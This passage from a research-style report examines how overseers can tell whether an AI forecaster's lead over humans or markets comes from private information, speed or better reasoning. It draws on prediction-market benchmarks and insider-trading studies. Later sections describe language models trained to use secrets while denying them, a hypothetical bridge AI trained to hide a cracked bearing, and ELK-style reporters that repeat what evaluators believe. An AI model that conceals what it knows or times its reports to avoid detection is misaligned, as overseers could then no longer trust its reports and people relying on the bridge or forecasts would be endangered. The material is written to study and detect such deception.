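The broadest recent comparison with market prices is less favourable to AI. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what web search services returned for 150 open questions from the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on 14 September 2026. They later gave the saved pages to five language models. On the 144 questions they could score, the last forecasts before each event had these Brier scores:

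| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

Even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone, so these models didn't show the benefit that Bridgewater's system had. One likely reason is that they read a fixed set of pages, while Bridgewater's agents chose their own searches and followed them up. In Bridgewater's test on live markets, switching search off worsened its system's Brier score from 0.10 to 0.36. Stronger models than these five also exist, so the comparison doesn't show the best that AI can do.

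An AI did much better in a narrower field. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained a model to predict whether announced company takeovers would go through. Twelve research agents read merger agreements, regulatory filings and shareholder records, and the model turned their findings into probabilities. On 404 large deals in 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025, it scored 0.151, better than the 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices. General-purpose models given the same research scored between 0.201 and 0.259. The system's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it was not copying them.

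These are class-balanced Brier scores, which count the roughly 14 percent of deals that ended badly for shareholders as heavily as all the others put together. A deal with a 14 percent chance of ending badly gets the best expected score from a forecast of 50 percent, so the score doesn't reward honest probabilities. The market's forecast was also partly guesswork, because Jajal and colleagues had to estimate what each company's shares would be worth if its deal collapsed. The result is impressive, but beating the market on the ordinary Brier score would be stronger evidence that the system knew something traders didn't.

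*Forecasting Future Language*, a 2026 paper on markets about whether particular words will come up, also finds that combining the market's probability with a language model's improves predictions.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where they started trading in February, they lost 1.1 percent on average. Newer models have since replaced these six. Losing money is also only weak evidence of bad forecasting, because a trader also pays the gap between buying and selling prices and has to decide how much to bet.

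### Results against human experts

AI systems have caught up with human forecasters faster than with market prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest of the three overall, but the difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). It was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions.

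*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

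De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on 20 August 2026. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. So as of December 2026, the best specialised AI forecasters are about as good as the best human forecasters, but none of these comparisons shows an AI clearly beating heavily traded markets on a broad range of questions.

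An AI that was only as accurate as the experts would still be useful to them. When two unbiased forecasters have equal error variances, the formula gives each forecast a weight of one half, as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1. If the correlation is 0.7, the average of the two forecasts has 15 percent less error variance than either one alone.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim because an AI anchored to market trackers will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells human forecasts. But the worry is reasonable, because ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price, and an AI that repeats the price will look skilled.

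In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculates how a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the displayed market price unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better and a constant 50 percent forecast gets 50. Copying the price would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even when they saw the price, they would have scored higher by copying it.

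Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 were significantly worse. After a correction for running so many tests, no entry was significantly better, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters. The comparison was somewhat harsh on the entries because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price ForecastBench had displayed.

### When the AI has seen the answer

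An AI can also seem to improve on a market because the outcome was in its training data. The usual precaution is to use only questions that settled after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If a test covers several models, the questions have to settle after the latest cutoff. This is easy to get wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models without search, and treated questions that settled after 30 June 2025 as safely beyond the Claude models' training data. But the paper lists cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models.

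Questions that were still open when the developer released the model are safer to use. If that's impossible, the analyst can have the model forecast without search and check whether the results are suspiciously good. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after their questions had settled. Without search it scored 0.266, worse than answering 50 percent to every question, so it showed no sign of remembering the outcomes.

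Search can also reveal the answer. Researchers often test an AI on old questions and limit its search to pages dated before the forecast. But a page can keep its original date after an editor changes it, for example by turning a preview of a football match into a match report. Many pages have no date, and some filters let them through.

Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the questions had settled, with the date filters on, to measure how much later information got through. They could test the filters of three services. The results all but stated the outcome of 92 percent of the questions with the worst service and 43 percent with the best. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score improved from 0.224 with pages saved at the time of the original searches to 0.080 with the worst service's filtered pages. An analyst who trusted that filter would have concluded that Gemini was far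 ahead of the market.

Testers can prevent these leaks by saving the search results when the AI makes its forecast, or by testing only on events that haven't happened yet. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found no significant difference between 130 questions with saved news and 334 whose news came from later, date-filtered searches. Lu's models read only short summaries of articles, which may have removed some of the leaks. Jajal and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their merger system no access to the open web.

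Bridgewater's researchers ran their searches after the fact, so they checked the results for leaked information. They estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results contained a leak. Replacing every heavily flagged forecast with 50 percent changed the system's ForecastBench score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, when they read a sample of 502 search records by hand, they found that their automatic detector had caught only 16 of 25 leaks. They also ran the system on markets that were still open, where no leak was possible. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111. That is encouraging, but 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two.

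### Stale prices

An old market price gives a false advantage to any AI that has read more recent news. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the price shown to forecasters had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the price ten days later scored 0.0767. An AI could therefore beat the displayed price by 9 percent just by looking up the current price, a larger gain than the one in the worked example. If Bridgewater's ForecastBench comparison used the displayed price, more recent news may explain part of its system's lead.

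The analyst should record the price at the moment of the AI's last search and the time of the last trade at that price. She can then repeat the regression with the price from an hour, a day and a week later. If the AI's weight disappears when she uses the price from a day later, the market absorbed the AI's information within about a day.

Matching the times can also remove an unfair disadvantage for the model. A model without search has no information from after its training cutoff, while a market's closing price can reflect later news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) instead used the price on each model's cutoff date. The models still did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high, so missing news was not their only problem.

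### Knowledge, influence and speed

The encompassing test can separate knowledge from mere influence, which the two belief series could not do. Random numbers don't predict the length of a crack, so an AI that issued them for the engineers to copy would get no weight alongside the forecasts the engineers made before seeing it. Alongside forecasts that partly copied it, its weight would be negative. (The engineers must not be able to bring the outcome about themselves.)

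The effect of speed is harder to remove. If the AI absorbs a report in a minute and the engineers need three days, comparing forecasts made on the same afternoon will favor the AI for being fast. Both forecasts have to draw on everything published by the same cutoff, and both parties need time to absorb it. For the bridge, the authority could freeze a copy of the archive on Monday and let the engineers work from it until they finish. If the AI's Monday forecast still improves on theirs, speed isn't the reason. Nobody can freeze a market this way, because traders keep reading the news. The nearest equivalent is a price taken after a period with little news.

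*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) doesn't test an AI, but it shows how much careful timing can establish. It compares Kalshi's prices with public forecasts at each hour the forecasts update. On the morning of the day being forecast, the market's error was still 11 percent lower than that of the NBM, a public forecast that blends several weather models. Around the NBM's release times, the NBM moved towards the market's existing forecast about four times as much as the market moved towards the NBM, so traders weren't simply waiting to read it. They may still have been quicker to use the latest thermometer readings, because a forecast published at nine o'clock is based on older measurements.

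The market's lead over a combination of the public forecasts, with their biases removed, was much smaller than its lead over any single forecast. Much of the larger lead could therefore have come from better inference, that is, from combining public information well. The small lead that remained could come from still better inference or from information the forecasts didn't contain.

The test can't show whether a forecaster saw a new fact or reasoned better from old ones, because the forecast improves by the same amount either way. The gap between the market and the models in *ForecastGym* contains examples of both. For one new album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while traders put a 99 percent chance on more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, and the traders had probably been watching sales trackers that the searches didn't reach. Another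 question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All the models had read about the limits, but three of them put the chance between 43 and 60 percent, while the market put it at 6 percent. Both questions add to the market's lead in the Brier score, and Tao and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had kept a copy of every page the models read.

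## Trials in which the source of the advantage is known

Tao and colleagues could explain the album and the canal because they knew what each model had read. Researchers almost never know this about traders. Two exceptions are illegal insider trading, where prosecutors work out who learned what and when, and large share purchases that investors must later disclose by law. In both cases, researchers can test whether a measure designed to detect private information works on days when they know somebody was trading on it.

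### Prosecuted insiders

Dealers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. If they suspect such people are in the market, they should widen the gap between their buying and selling prices and move both prices further after each order. Economists have built many measures of informed trading on this idea. The effective spread is twice the distance between the trade price and the midpoint of the quoted prices. Kyle's lambda is how far the price moves per unit of net buying. Absolute order imbalance is $|B-S|/(B+S)$, where $B$ and $S$ are the day's numbers of buy and sell orders.

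In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern (2020) tested these and other measures on illegal insider trades. The sample covers 410 events at 312 firms between 1996 and 2013, just over half of them mergers or takeovers (Ahern, 2018, the working paper of the same title). The legal filings record when the original source leaked the news, when the tip passed from one person to the next and, in most cases, the exact days the insiders traded. For each event, Ahern took the 119 trading days that ended two days before the public announcement. Insiders traded on 4.6 percent of these days. Ahern compared days within the same event so that lasting differences between firms would not look like signs of insider trading.

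The simplest comparisons showed almost no link between the measures and insider trading. In the 40 days before good news, the share of events with insider trading on a given day rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent, while the measures stayed flat or fell slightly. Ahern suggests that insiders who can wait trade on days when trading is cheap, which is when the measures are low. To test this, he let the effect of each measure depend on how soon the news would come out. A wider quoted spread went with slightly less insider trading when the announcement was far off, and slightly more when it was close. For a typical widening, the difference between the two cases was 1.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the 4.6 percent average.

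The way regulators find cases could also bias the results. FINRA, the American securities industry's own regulator, runs a program that scans market data for suspicious trades. If the program looks for wide spreads, the cases that reach court will tend to have wide spreads even if insider trading doesn't cause them. Ahern therefore checked whether each measure worked equally well in cases that involved FINRA and cases that didn't.

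In the published version, only absolute order imbalance and the effective spread reliably predicted insider trading on short-lived information. In the 2018 version, the two reliable predictors were absolute order imbalance and the autocorrelation of orders (the tendency of purchases to follow purchases). Only order imbalance was reliable in both, so the evidence for it is the strongest. In both versions, no measure reliably predicted insider trading on long-lasting information.

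The working paper splits the events at the median time between leak and announcement, which was nine days. That time averaged four days in the faster half and 43 in the slower half. The bridge photographs, which stayed private for three weeks, would fall in the slower half.

The insiders also differed in skill. When they were not in a hurry, fund managers, analysts and corporate managers were the most likely to pick days when trading was cheap, while junior employees and small business owners traded as much on expensive days as on cheap ones. If the same holds for AI systems, the more capable ones will be harder to catch.

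### Investors who must disclose their trades

An American investor who buys more than 5 percent of a company's shares and wants to influence its management must soon file a form called Schedule 13D, which lists every trade the investor made in those shares over the previous 60 days. These investors know that they are about to intervene, which is valuable information the market doesn't have.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) collected 1,725 such filings from 2001 to 2010. The share price beat the market by about 6 percent between ten days before the filing and one day after it. It beat the market by 0.62 percent on average on days when the investors traded, and did slightly worse than the market on days when they didn't, so their trades seem to have moved prices. But Kyle's lambda, which should rise when informed people trade, was about 27 percent lower on the days they traded (12.35 against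 16.85). Another standard measure, which estimates the probability that a trade comes from someone informed, was more than 10 percent lower during the 60 days than in the same period a year earlier.

In one later example, Icahn Capital bought about 7.5 percent of Chesapeake Energy in the weeks before it filed on 25 May 2012. It traded on 18 days, and a common measure of how hard the shares were to trade was 38 percent lower on those days than on the other days of the disclosure period.

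*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, the published version (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015), gives two reasons. The investors chose days when the shares were easy to trade, and they used limit orders, which offer to buy at a set price and wait for a seller. Fos explains in a summary that someone who buys this way receives the gap between the buying and selling prices instead of paying it. Limit orders also cause errors in the usual algorithm for deciding whether a buyer or a seller started a trade. According to slides for *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016), the algorithm often labelled these investors' purchases as sales.

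The slides also extend Kyle's model of an insider who spreads out her trades. In the extension, the amount of uninformed trading varies over time. In the simplest case, where nobody can predict those changes, Kyle's lambda at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is a constant that reflects how much private information the insider started with, and $\sigma_t$ is the current volatility of uninformed trading. When $\sigma_t$ rises, lambda falls and the insider trades more aggressively. The two effects cancel, so her information reaches the price at the same steady rate as in Kyle's original model. All the variation in lambda over time comes from the uninformed traders, so its daily changes provide no information about the insider.

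In an AI's belief log, the equivalent of a busy trading day is a day when many reports reach the archive. If the AI waited until such a day to log a revision based on private photographs, some public item would probably seem to justify the revision. Asking the AI for daily estimates wouldn't prevent this, because it could repeat its old estimate until then.

### Over 5,000 illegal trades

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Chasing private information*, used a larger set of insider-trading cases. Their companion paper, *Becker Meets Kyle* (2019), reports that the set has over 5,000 trades in 840 firms from 1995 to 2015. A 2017 draft of theirs, with 615 firms, explains the design. For each day an insider traded, they compared the firm's measures with their values 21 to 35 trading days earlier, then subtracted the change over the same period in firms of similar size in the same industry.

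Six of the nine measures based on shares changed significantly, but only one, the day's price range, moved in the direction that theory predicts. Seven of the eight based on options changed significantly, and more of those moved in the predicted direction. In the published version, the gap between buying and selling prices was on average 10 percent narrower for shares and 20 percent narrower for options when insiders were trading. The insiders' trades were large enough to notice, since in the draft they made up more than 10 percent of the day's volume in shares and more than 30 percent in options.

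Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also worried that regulators might catch only the insiders who disturb the market. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid people for useful tips, and a case that starts with a tip doesn't depend on unusual market data. The measures behaved much the same in cases that started with tips as in the others.

The draft's results on short-lived information differ from Ahern's. Across all the assets in the draft, measured trading costs were low even when the insider had received the tip within three trading days of the announcement and so had little choice about when to trade. Ahern points out that Kacperczyk and Pagnotta did not adjust for patterns common to all firms as an announcement approaches. That could explain the difference, but some doubt remains about whether even brief private access can be reliably detected.

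The companion paper examines how the insiders traded. They had the information for 28 days on average. About 80 percent of them split their trades, and the median splitter spread them over 71 percent of the time available. After the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 raised the expected penalties, insiders became less likely to place large trades. Similarly, a developer who penalises an AI for sudden, unexplained revisions might get smaller revisions but just as much undisclosed information.

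None of these studies tested IS or ILS. They tested measures built from orders and quoted prices, which a belief log doesn't contain, so their findings about which measures worked and how large the effects were don't carry over to an AI. The insider-trading cases that Patel and colleagues collected are still the closest thing to a test of the shares themselves. The warning that does carry over is that well-founded measures can fail, or move the wrong way, when the informed party chooses when to act. Economists discovered this only by checking the measures against cases where they knew the answer.

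Researchers who rely on court records also can't be sure how often a measure gives a false alarm, because a day without a prosecuted trade may still include trades by an insider nobody caught. A planned trial avoids this problem because the developer decides what each copy of an AI receives, and so knows which copies received no inside information.

### A trial with four copies of one model

The developer prepares archives for 50 bridges, preferably simulated ones, so that the model can't have met them in training. Four copies of the same model estimate the remaining life of every bridge each day, and so does a team of overseers. The copies can't communicate, and the overseers never see their estimates, which rules out deference. The copies differ as follows:

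- One copy receives a private document, such as a set of bearing photographs, five days before it enters the archive.
- Another gets an earlier news feed, which delivers each public item as soon as the archive receives it. The overseers open the same items five days later.
- Another gets ten times the usual computing time but reads the archive only when the overseers do.
- The last gets no advantage. It reads the archive when the overseers do, with the usual computing time, and receives an irrelevant document so that extra reading alone can't set it apart.

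The news feed must not deliver news before it is published. Otherwise, the second copy would have private access, like the clients who paid to receive the consumer sentiment index two seconds early.

The private document and the news feed should give leads of the same length, or an analyst could tell them apart by the length of the lead alone. The overseers can easily arrange this by opening every item on the fifth day in both cases. An item from the news feed will have been in the archive since the first day, while the private document is added on the fifth.

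Before the analysts start, the developer should check that each advantage is real. The photographs have to change the first copy's estimate, and the extra computing time has to produce conclusions that the ordinary copy doesn't reach. Otherwise, a test that finds no advantage might be correct.

The analysts don't know which copy produced which log. Each analyst should see only one copy's log for a given bridge, since overseers in real life have only one AI to judge. The developer releases the evidence in stages, starting with the two belief series, then adding the dated public record, and finally the outcomes along with forecasts that the overseers made from a frozen archive with plenty of time. At each stage, the analysts give a probability for each of the four explanations. The tests should show the following:

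| Copy | Lead in the two series | AI's past still helps after adding the dated record | AI's revisions predict later archive items | AI improves on forecasts from the frozen archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier news feed | Yes | No | No | No |
| More computing time | Only if the overseers catch up | Only if the overseers catch up | No | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No | No | No |

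The first stage also tests the trial itself. Analysts who have only the two series should do no better than chance at telling the private document from the news feed. If they do better, something other than the lead has revealed the answer, and the developer may need to put the photographs and the news items in the same format.

The copy with no advantage serves as a baseline as well as a check for mistakes. If the model's answers are steadier than the overseers', this copy may still get a high IS and CS, and its scores show how much of the other copies' scores comes from steadiness. It may also get some weight alongside the overseers' forecasts just from averaging out noise. The analyst should therefore compare the other copies' scores with this copy's scores rather than with zero.

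### Counting false alarms and misses

A false alarm is a copy that a test flags for an advantage it doesn't have, and a miss is a copy with the advantage that the test fails to flag. Suppose an analyst uses the dated record to decide whether each log shows private access, with 50 logs from each copy:

| Copy | Logs flagged for private access | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | 40 of 50 | 20% misses |
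| Earlier news feed | 10 of 50 | 20% false alarms |
| More computing time | 15 of 50 | 30% false alarms |
| Nothing | 2 of 50 | 4% false alarms |

The overall false alarm rate of 27 in 150, or 18 percent, isn't much use because an authority investigates only when its AI has a lead, so it will rarely meet the easy case in the last row. If 5 percent of leads came from private access and the rest came equally from speed and better inference, the test would correctly flag 40 of every 1,000 leads and wrongly flag about 238. Only about one flag in seven would be right. The flags might still be worth following up if looking through the AI's input log takes an hour, but they wouldn't justify accusing anyone of running a secret feed.

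Fifty bridges also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 10 false alarms in 50, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 11 to 33 percent. Testing fresh copies on the same bridges adds less information than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes on a given bridge, so the money is better spent on more bridges.

The finance studies suggest varying how long the document stays private and how freely the copy can time its revisions. The developer could publish half the documents after four days and half after 43, matching the averages in Ahern's faster and slower halves. Some copies could publish an estimate every day, and others only when they choose to. Copies with no reason to hide a document may revise at once, which would make the tests look better than they are, so the developer should also train some copies with a penalty for large revisions.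 If AI systems behave like insiders, most of the misses will come from copies that have long-lasting information, a free choice of timing and a reason to keep quiet.

### Delaying the AI's inputs

An authority can also experiment on an AI it already uses. From the log alone, it can learn only the total lead, $L = k + r$, where $k$ is the part of the lead before publication, in days, and $r$ is the overseers' delay after publication. It can separate the two by delaying the AI's private feed.

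Suppose the authority holds back the robot's photographs by $D$ days, and the AI reads the archive as soon as anything arrives there. The AI now learns of the crack either when the delayed photographs reach it or when the contractor files them, whichever is earlier. Its lead becomes

$$L(D) = k + r - \min(D, k)$$

With $k = 3$ and $r = 2$, the lead is five days without a delay, four with a one-day delay and two with a three-day delay. Longer delays make no difference, because by then the AI gets the photographs from the archive. The lead therefore stops shrinking when the delay reaches $k$, the number of days of private access. For a single kind of item, switching the feed off completely would give the same value of $k$, but trying several delays also shows whether some items stay private for a day and others for a month.

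The authority should delay one source at a time. Delaying everything the AI reads would shorten almost any lead based on new information, so it wouldn't separate the explanations. A three-day delay to a single source would change a five-day lead as follows:

| Source of the lead | Lead with the robot's feed delayed | Lead with new archive items delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that the archive receives three days later | 2 days | 5 days |
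| Faster reading of new reports | 5 days | 2 days |
| A new conclusion from new readings | 5 days | 2 days |
| A new conclusion from old readings | 5 days | 5 days |

The second and third rows are the same, so delays can't distinguish faster reading from better inference when both depend on new items. In the last row, the AI has had the strain readings for years, and holding back this week's items makes no difference.

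If the overseers simply copy the AI, delaying its inputs by three days won't shorten its lead at all, because both the AI and the overseers will move three days later. The analyst should therefore check the dates of the overseers' revisions as well as the length of the lead. If only the AI's inputs are delayed and the overseers also start revising three days later, they must be getting something from the AI.

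Holding back crack photographs from a system that protects a bridge is dangerous. It is safer to leave the working AI alone and run a second copy on the delayed feed, with its estimates going only into the log. The two can then be compared every day on the same bridge in the same weather. The second copy must not have access to the first one's notes. Because the overseers still see the working AI's estimates, this method can't detect whether they are copying them. To test for that, the authority could delay the AI's published estimate instead of its inputs, with an automatic alarm that overrides the delay for any large drop.

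### Giving the overseers the same feed and more time

The authority can give the overseers the same advantage as the AI, rather than removing that advantage with a delay, and see whether they reach the AI's estimate. This distinguishes faster reading from better inference, which a delay often cannot do.

Suppose the AI estimates 22 years and the engineers estimate 30. A second team, which hasn't seen the AI's estimate, receives the archive as it stood when the AI acted and works on it with no time limit. If the team also reaches 22, the first engineers only lacked time. If it stops at 28, it then receives everything else the AI had, including the photographs, again with no time limit. If it then reaches 23, time accounts for two years of the eight-year gap and the extra information for five. The remaining year could come from better inference or from an error by the AI, and only a later measurement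 of the bridge can settle which.

The split between the feed and time depends on which is added first. Suppose another team gets the photographs first but has only an afternoon, and reaches 26. With more time, it also reaches 23. The feed now accounts for four years and time for three, because photographs are less useful to people who have little time to study them. The information share has the same problem when the two parties' surprises are correlated, and in both cases the remedy is to report both orders. In the trial, this takes two teams, since engineers can't forget photographs they have already seen.

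A team that knows the AI has found something will look harder than the original engineers did. It may try the temperature correction only because somebody hinted that the archive contains a surprise. The authority should therefore include bridges on which the AI had no advantage, without saying which they are. It should also set a deadline in advance, because a team allowed to work "as long as it likes" could take ten years. Recording the team's estimate after a day, a week and a month would show whether it was still getting closer to the AI's when it stopped.

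Assigning two teams of engineers to every bridge would be very expensive, so most authorities would do it only when the lead is large enough to change a decision.

### Models trained to deny what they know

So far, the copies in the trial report honestly, though some may do so slowly. It should also include copies that use a fact while denying that they know it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of such models and released them publicly:

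- One family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as an order to answer in three sentences, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
- The third gives advice that fits a user of one sex, and when asked says that it has no information about the user's sex.

The encoded instruction comes closest to private access because the model receives the fact as an input. In the other two families, the model had to infer the fact from training examples that never stated it.

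Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that they could do well only by using those secrets. The third family, for example, answered questions whose correct answer depended on the user's sex and could not be guessed from the wording. The trained models did about as well as the original model with the secret in its prompt. Without the secret, the original model scored at or near chance. A trial with copies needs the same check, because a copy that denies knowing about a crack may really not know.

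A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some methods for helping it used only the text going into and out of the audited model, while others read that model's internal activity. The best text-only methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's sex, but much less often on the secret word. Reading internal activity usually helped too, though less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so there may be no trace of it to find then. Overseers who can read an AI's internal activity might therefore do better to read it during a task that needs the fact, such as planning lorry routes over the bridge, than while asking whether the bearing is cracked.

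Cywiński and colleagues also found that a test case can be too easy. In an earlier draft, they trained two of the families only on material related to the secret. This biased the models' internal activity so strongly towards the secret that methods for reading that activity worked unrealistically well on the secret word. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. As a further check, they applied the same internal methods to the original models. This didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

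For the bridge trial, a developer could train a fifth copy to know about a cracked bearing, route heavy lorries elsewhere, and keep reporting 30 years. Its reports would contain no lead, so every test based on reports should miss it. If an analyst catches it from the reports alone, the training has probably left some accidental mark in them. Tests based on its routing decisions have a fair chance of catching it, because the lorries would start avoiding the bridge before the engineers had a reason to move them.

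The success rates for these models are probably higher than overseers could expect with a real AI. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was the user's sex, it had only two answers to choose from. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each learned its secret in a single round of training. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets learned over longer, more varied training may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

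## What the methods offer for eliciting latent knowledge

The developer deliberately trained the model to be dishonest and hide a cracked bearing. The worry behind eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is that a developer could get much the same reports by accident, after rewarding only correct answers. This case is hard for timing tests because they mostly rely on an AI's reports.

### The diamond and the two reporters

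In the vault that Christiano and colleagues describe, a component called the predictor forecasts the camera footage that would follow each sequence of actions. A search procedure then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. The rating depends only on the footage, so a sequence that stops a robber gets the same rating as one that lets him swap the diamond for a convincing fake, if both produce the same footage.

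The reporter builds on the predictor's work to answer questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor represents the world as a network of variables, perhaps with one for each position in space that records what is there. People have their own network with coarser variables, such as whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and gives the matching answer in human terms. A human simulator instead uses the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

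The direct translator and the human simulator score alike in training because the cases that people can label with confidence come from a weak AI whose tampering, if any, is obvious. In those cases, what a person would believe is also what happened. Given 10,000 of them, both reporters can answer every one correctly, and another 10,000 wouldn't separate them. Careless labelling can give the human simulator the higher score. If people mislabel 50 of the 10,000 cases in a consistent way, it can match every label, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

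### Why correct feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They count an answer as honest if it is the value the AI itself considers most probable, given what it has observed. An evaluator gives the AI one point if its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and nothing otherwise. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The evaluator's best guess is correct in every training situation.
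- The evaluator's best guess is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between AIs that get the best possible score in training, so that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an AI that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of what the AI itself believes. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

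The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals. An AI that always gives the evaluator's answer therefore gets full marks, and a method that uses only the marks cannot reject it. When the evaluator is wrong, this AI repeats the error. As in the proof about two belief series, two different explanations produce the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help.

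The theorem shows that a dishonest AI is possible but doesn't show that one is likely. If gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) favours direct translators, honesty could be the normal result. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens when developers use the AI's internal activity to choose between AIs with equal scores. Its other assumptions mostly make honesty easier. For example, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for the AI. Without that assumption, the problem would probably be harder.

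They also prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every AI with the best possible score is dishonest. For example, if engineers always overrate bridges with fresh paint, an AI must also overrate them to get the best score. The proof assumes that the AI's answers don't affect the facts its score depends on, which may not be true of a bridge AI whose estimates lead to weight limits.

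### Which reporters produce a lead

On 4 March the AI sees the photographs of the cracked bearing, and its own belief falls from 30 years to 22. The engineers revise their estimate as soon as anything reaches the archive. What the log shows depends on the kind of reporter that training produced. Besides the direct translator and the human simulator, there is a forward-looking simulator, which reports what it expects the engineers' estimate $O$ to be $h$ days later:

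$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\,O_{t+h}\,]$$

Developers could easily, without meaning to, train an AI to predict their future opinions. If they grade each answer three weeks after the AI gives it, using whatever they believe by then, the best-scoring answer is the one that matches what they will believe.

With $h = 21$, the reporters behave as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Forward-looking simulator |
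|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor files the photographs on 25 March | 22 on 4 March | 22 on 25 March | 22 on 4 March |
| The contractor never files them | 22 on 4 March | Stays at 30 | Stays at 30 |
| The bridge is sound, but the AI learns on 4 March that a forged report giving 15 years will arrive on 25 March | Stays at 30 | 15 on 25 March | 15 on 4 March |

The human simulator never leads the engineers, but the forward-looking simulator does whenever they are going to change their minds, even when they are about to be fooled. Its lead, though real, therefore doesn't show what the AI believes about the bridge.

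The hacked camera is like the second row. The footage keeps showing a diamond, so the owners never revise their belief, and without a revision there can be no lead. A direct translator would at least leave a lasting disagreement in the log, which the owners should investigate. A human simulator's log would look the same as one from a vault where nothing had happened.

A developer who controls when a private document becomes public can sometimes tell a direct translator from a forward-looking simulator. Suppose the document enters the archive $k$ days after the AI receives it, and the AI knows the date in advance. A direct translator leads by $k$ days, however large $k$ is. A forward-looking simulator leads by

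$$L = \min(k,\, h)$$

because it doesn't move until the engineers' change of mind comes within its horizon. With a filing delay of 60 days, the direct translator leads by 60 days and the simulator by 21. If the measured lead stops growing as the developer lengthens the delay, the AI is probably reporting the engineers' future beliefs. A simulator that forecasts their final belief has no such horizon, though, and only documents that never become public would expose it.

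The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a similar idea. One winning proposal imagines a robber who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched room. In successive versions of the robbery, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until it rises between two frames and no viewer could notice. The diamond is gone every time, so a direct translator's answer barely changes along the sequence, while a human simulator's answer flips when the screen becomes too fast to see. The proposal would penalise reporters for such jumps.

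The centre's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's internal state, but it can greatly change the world that state describes. Varying a filing date avoids this problem, because the developer defines the size of the change in days. But she can vary only facts she already knows, and an AI that reports those honestly may still answer every other question by simulating her beliefs.

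### Grading old answers with hindsight

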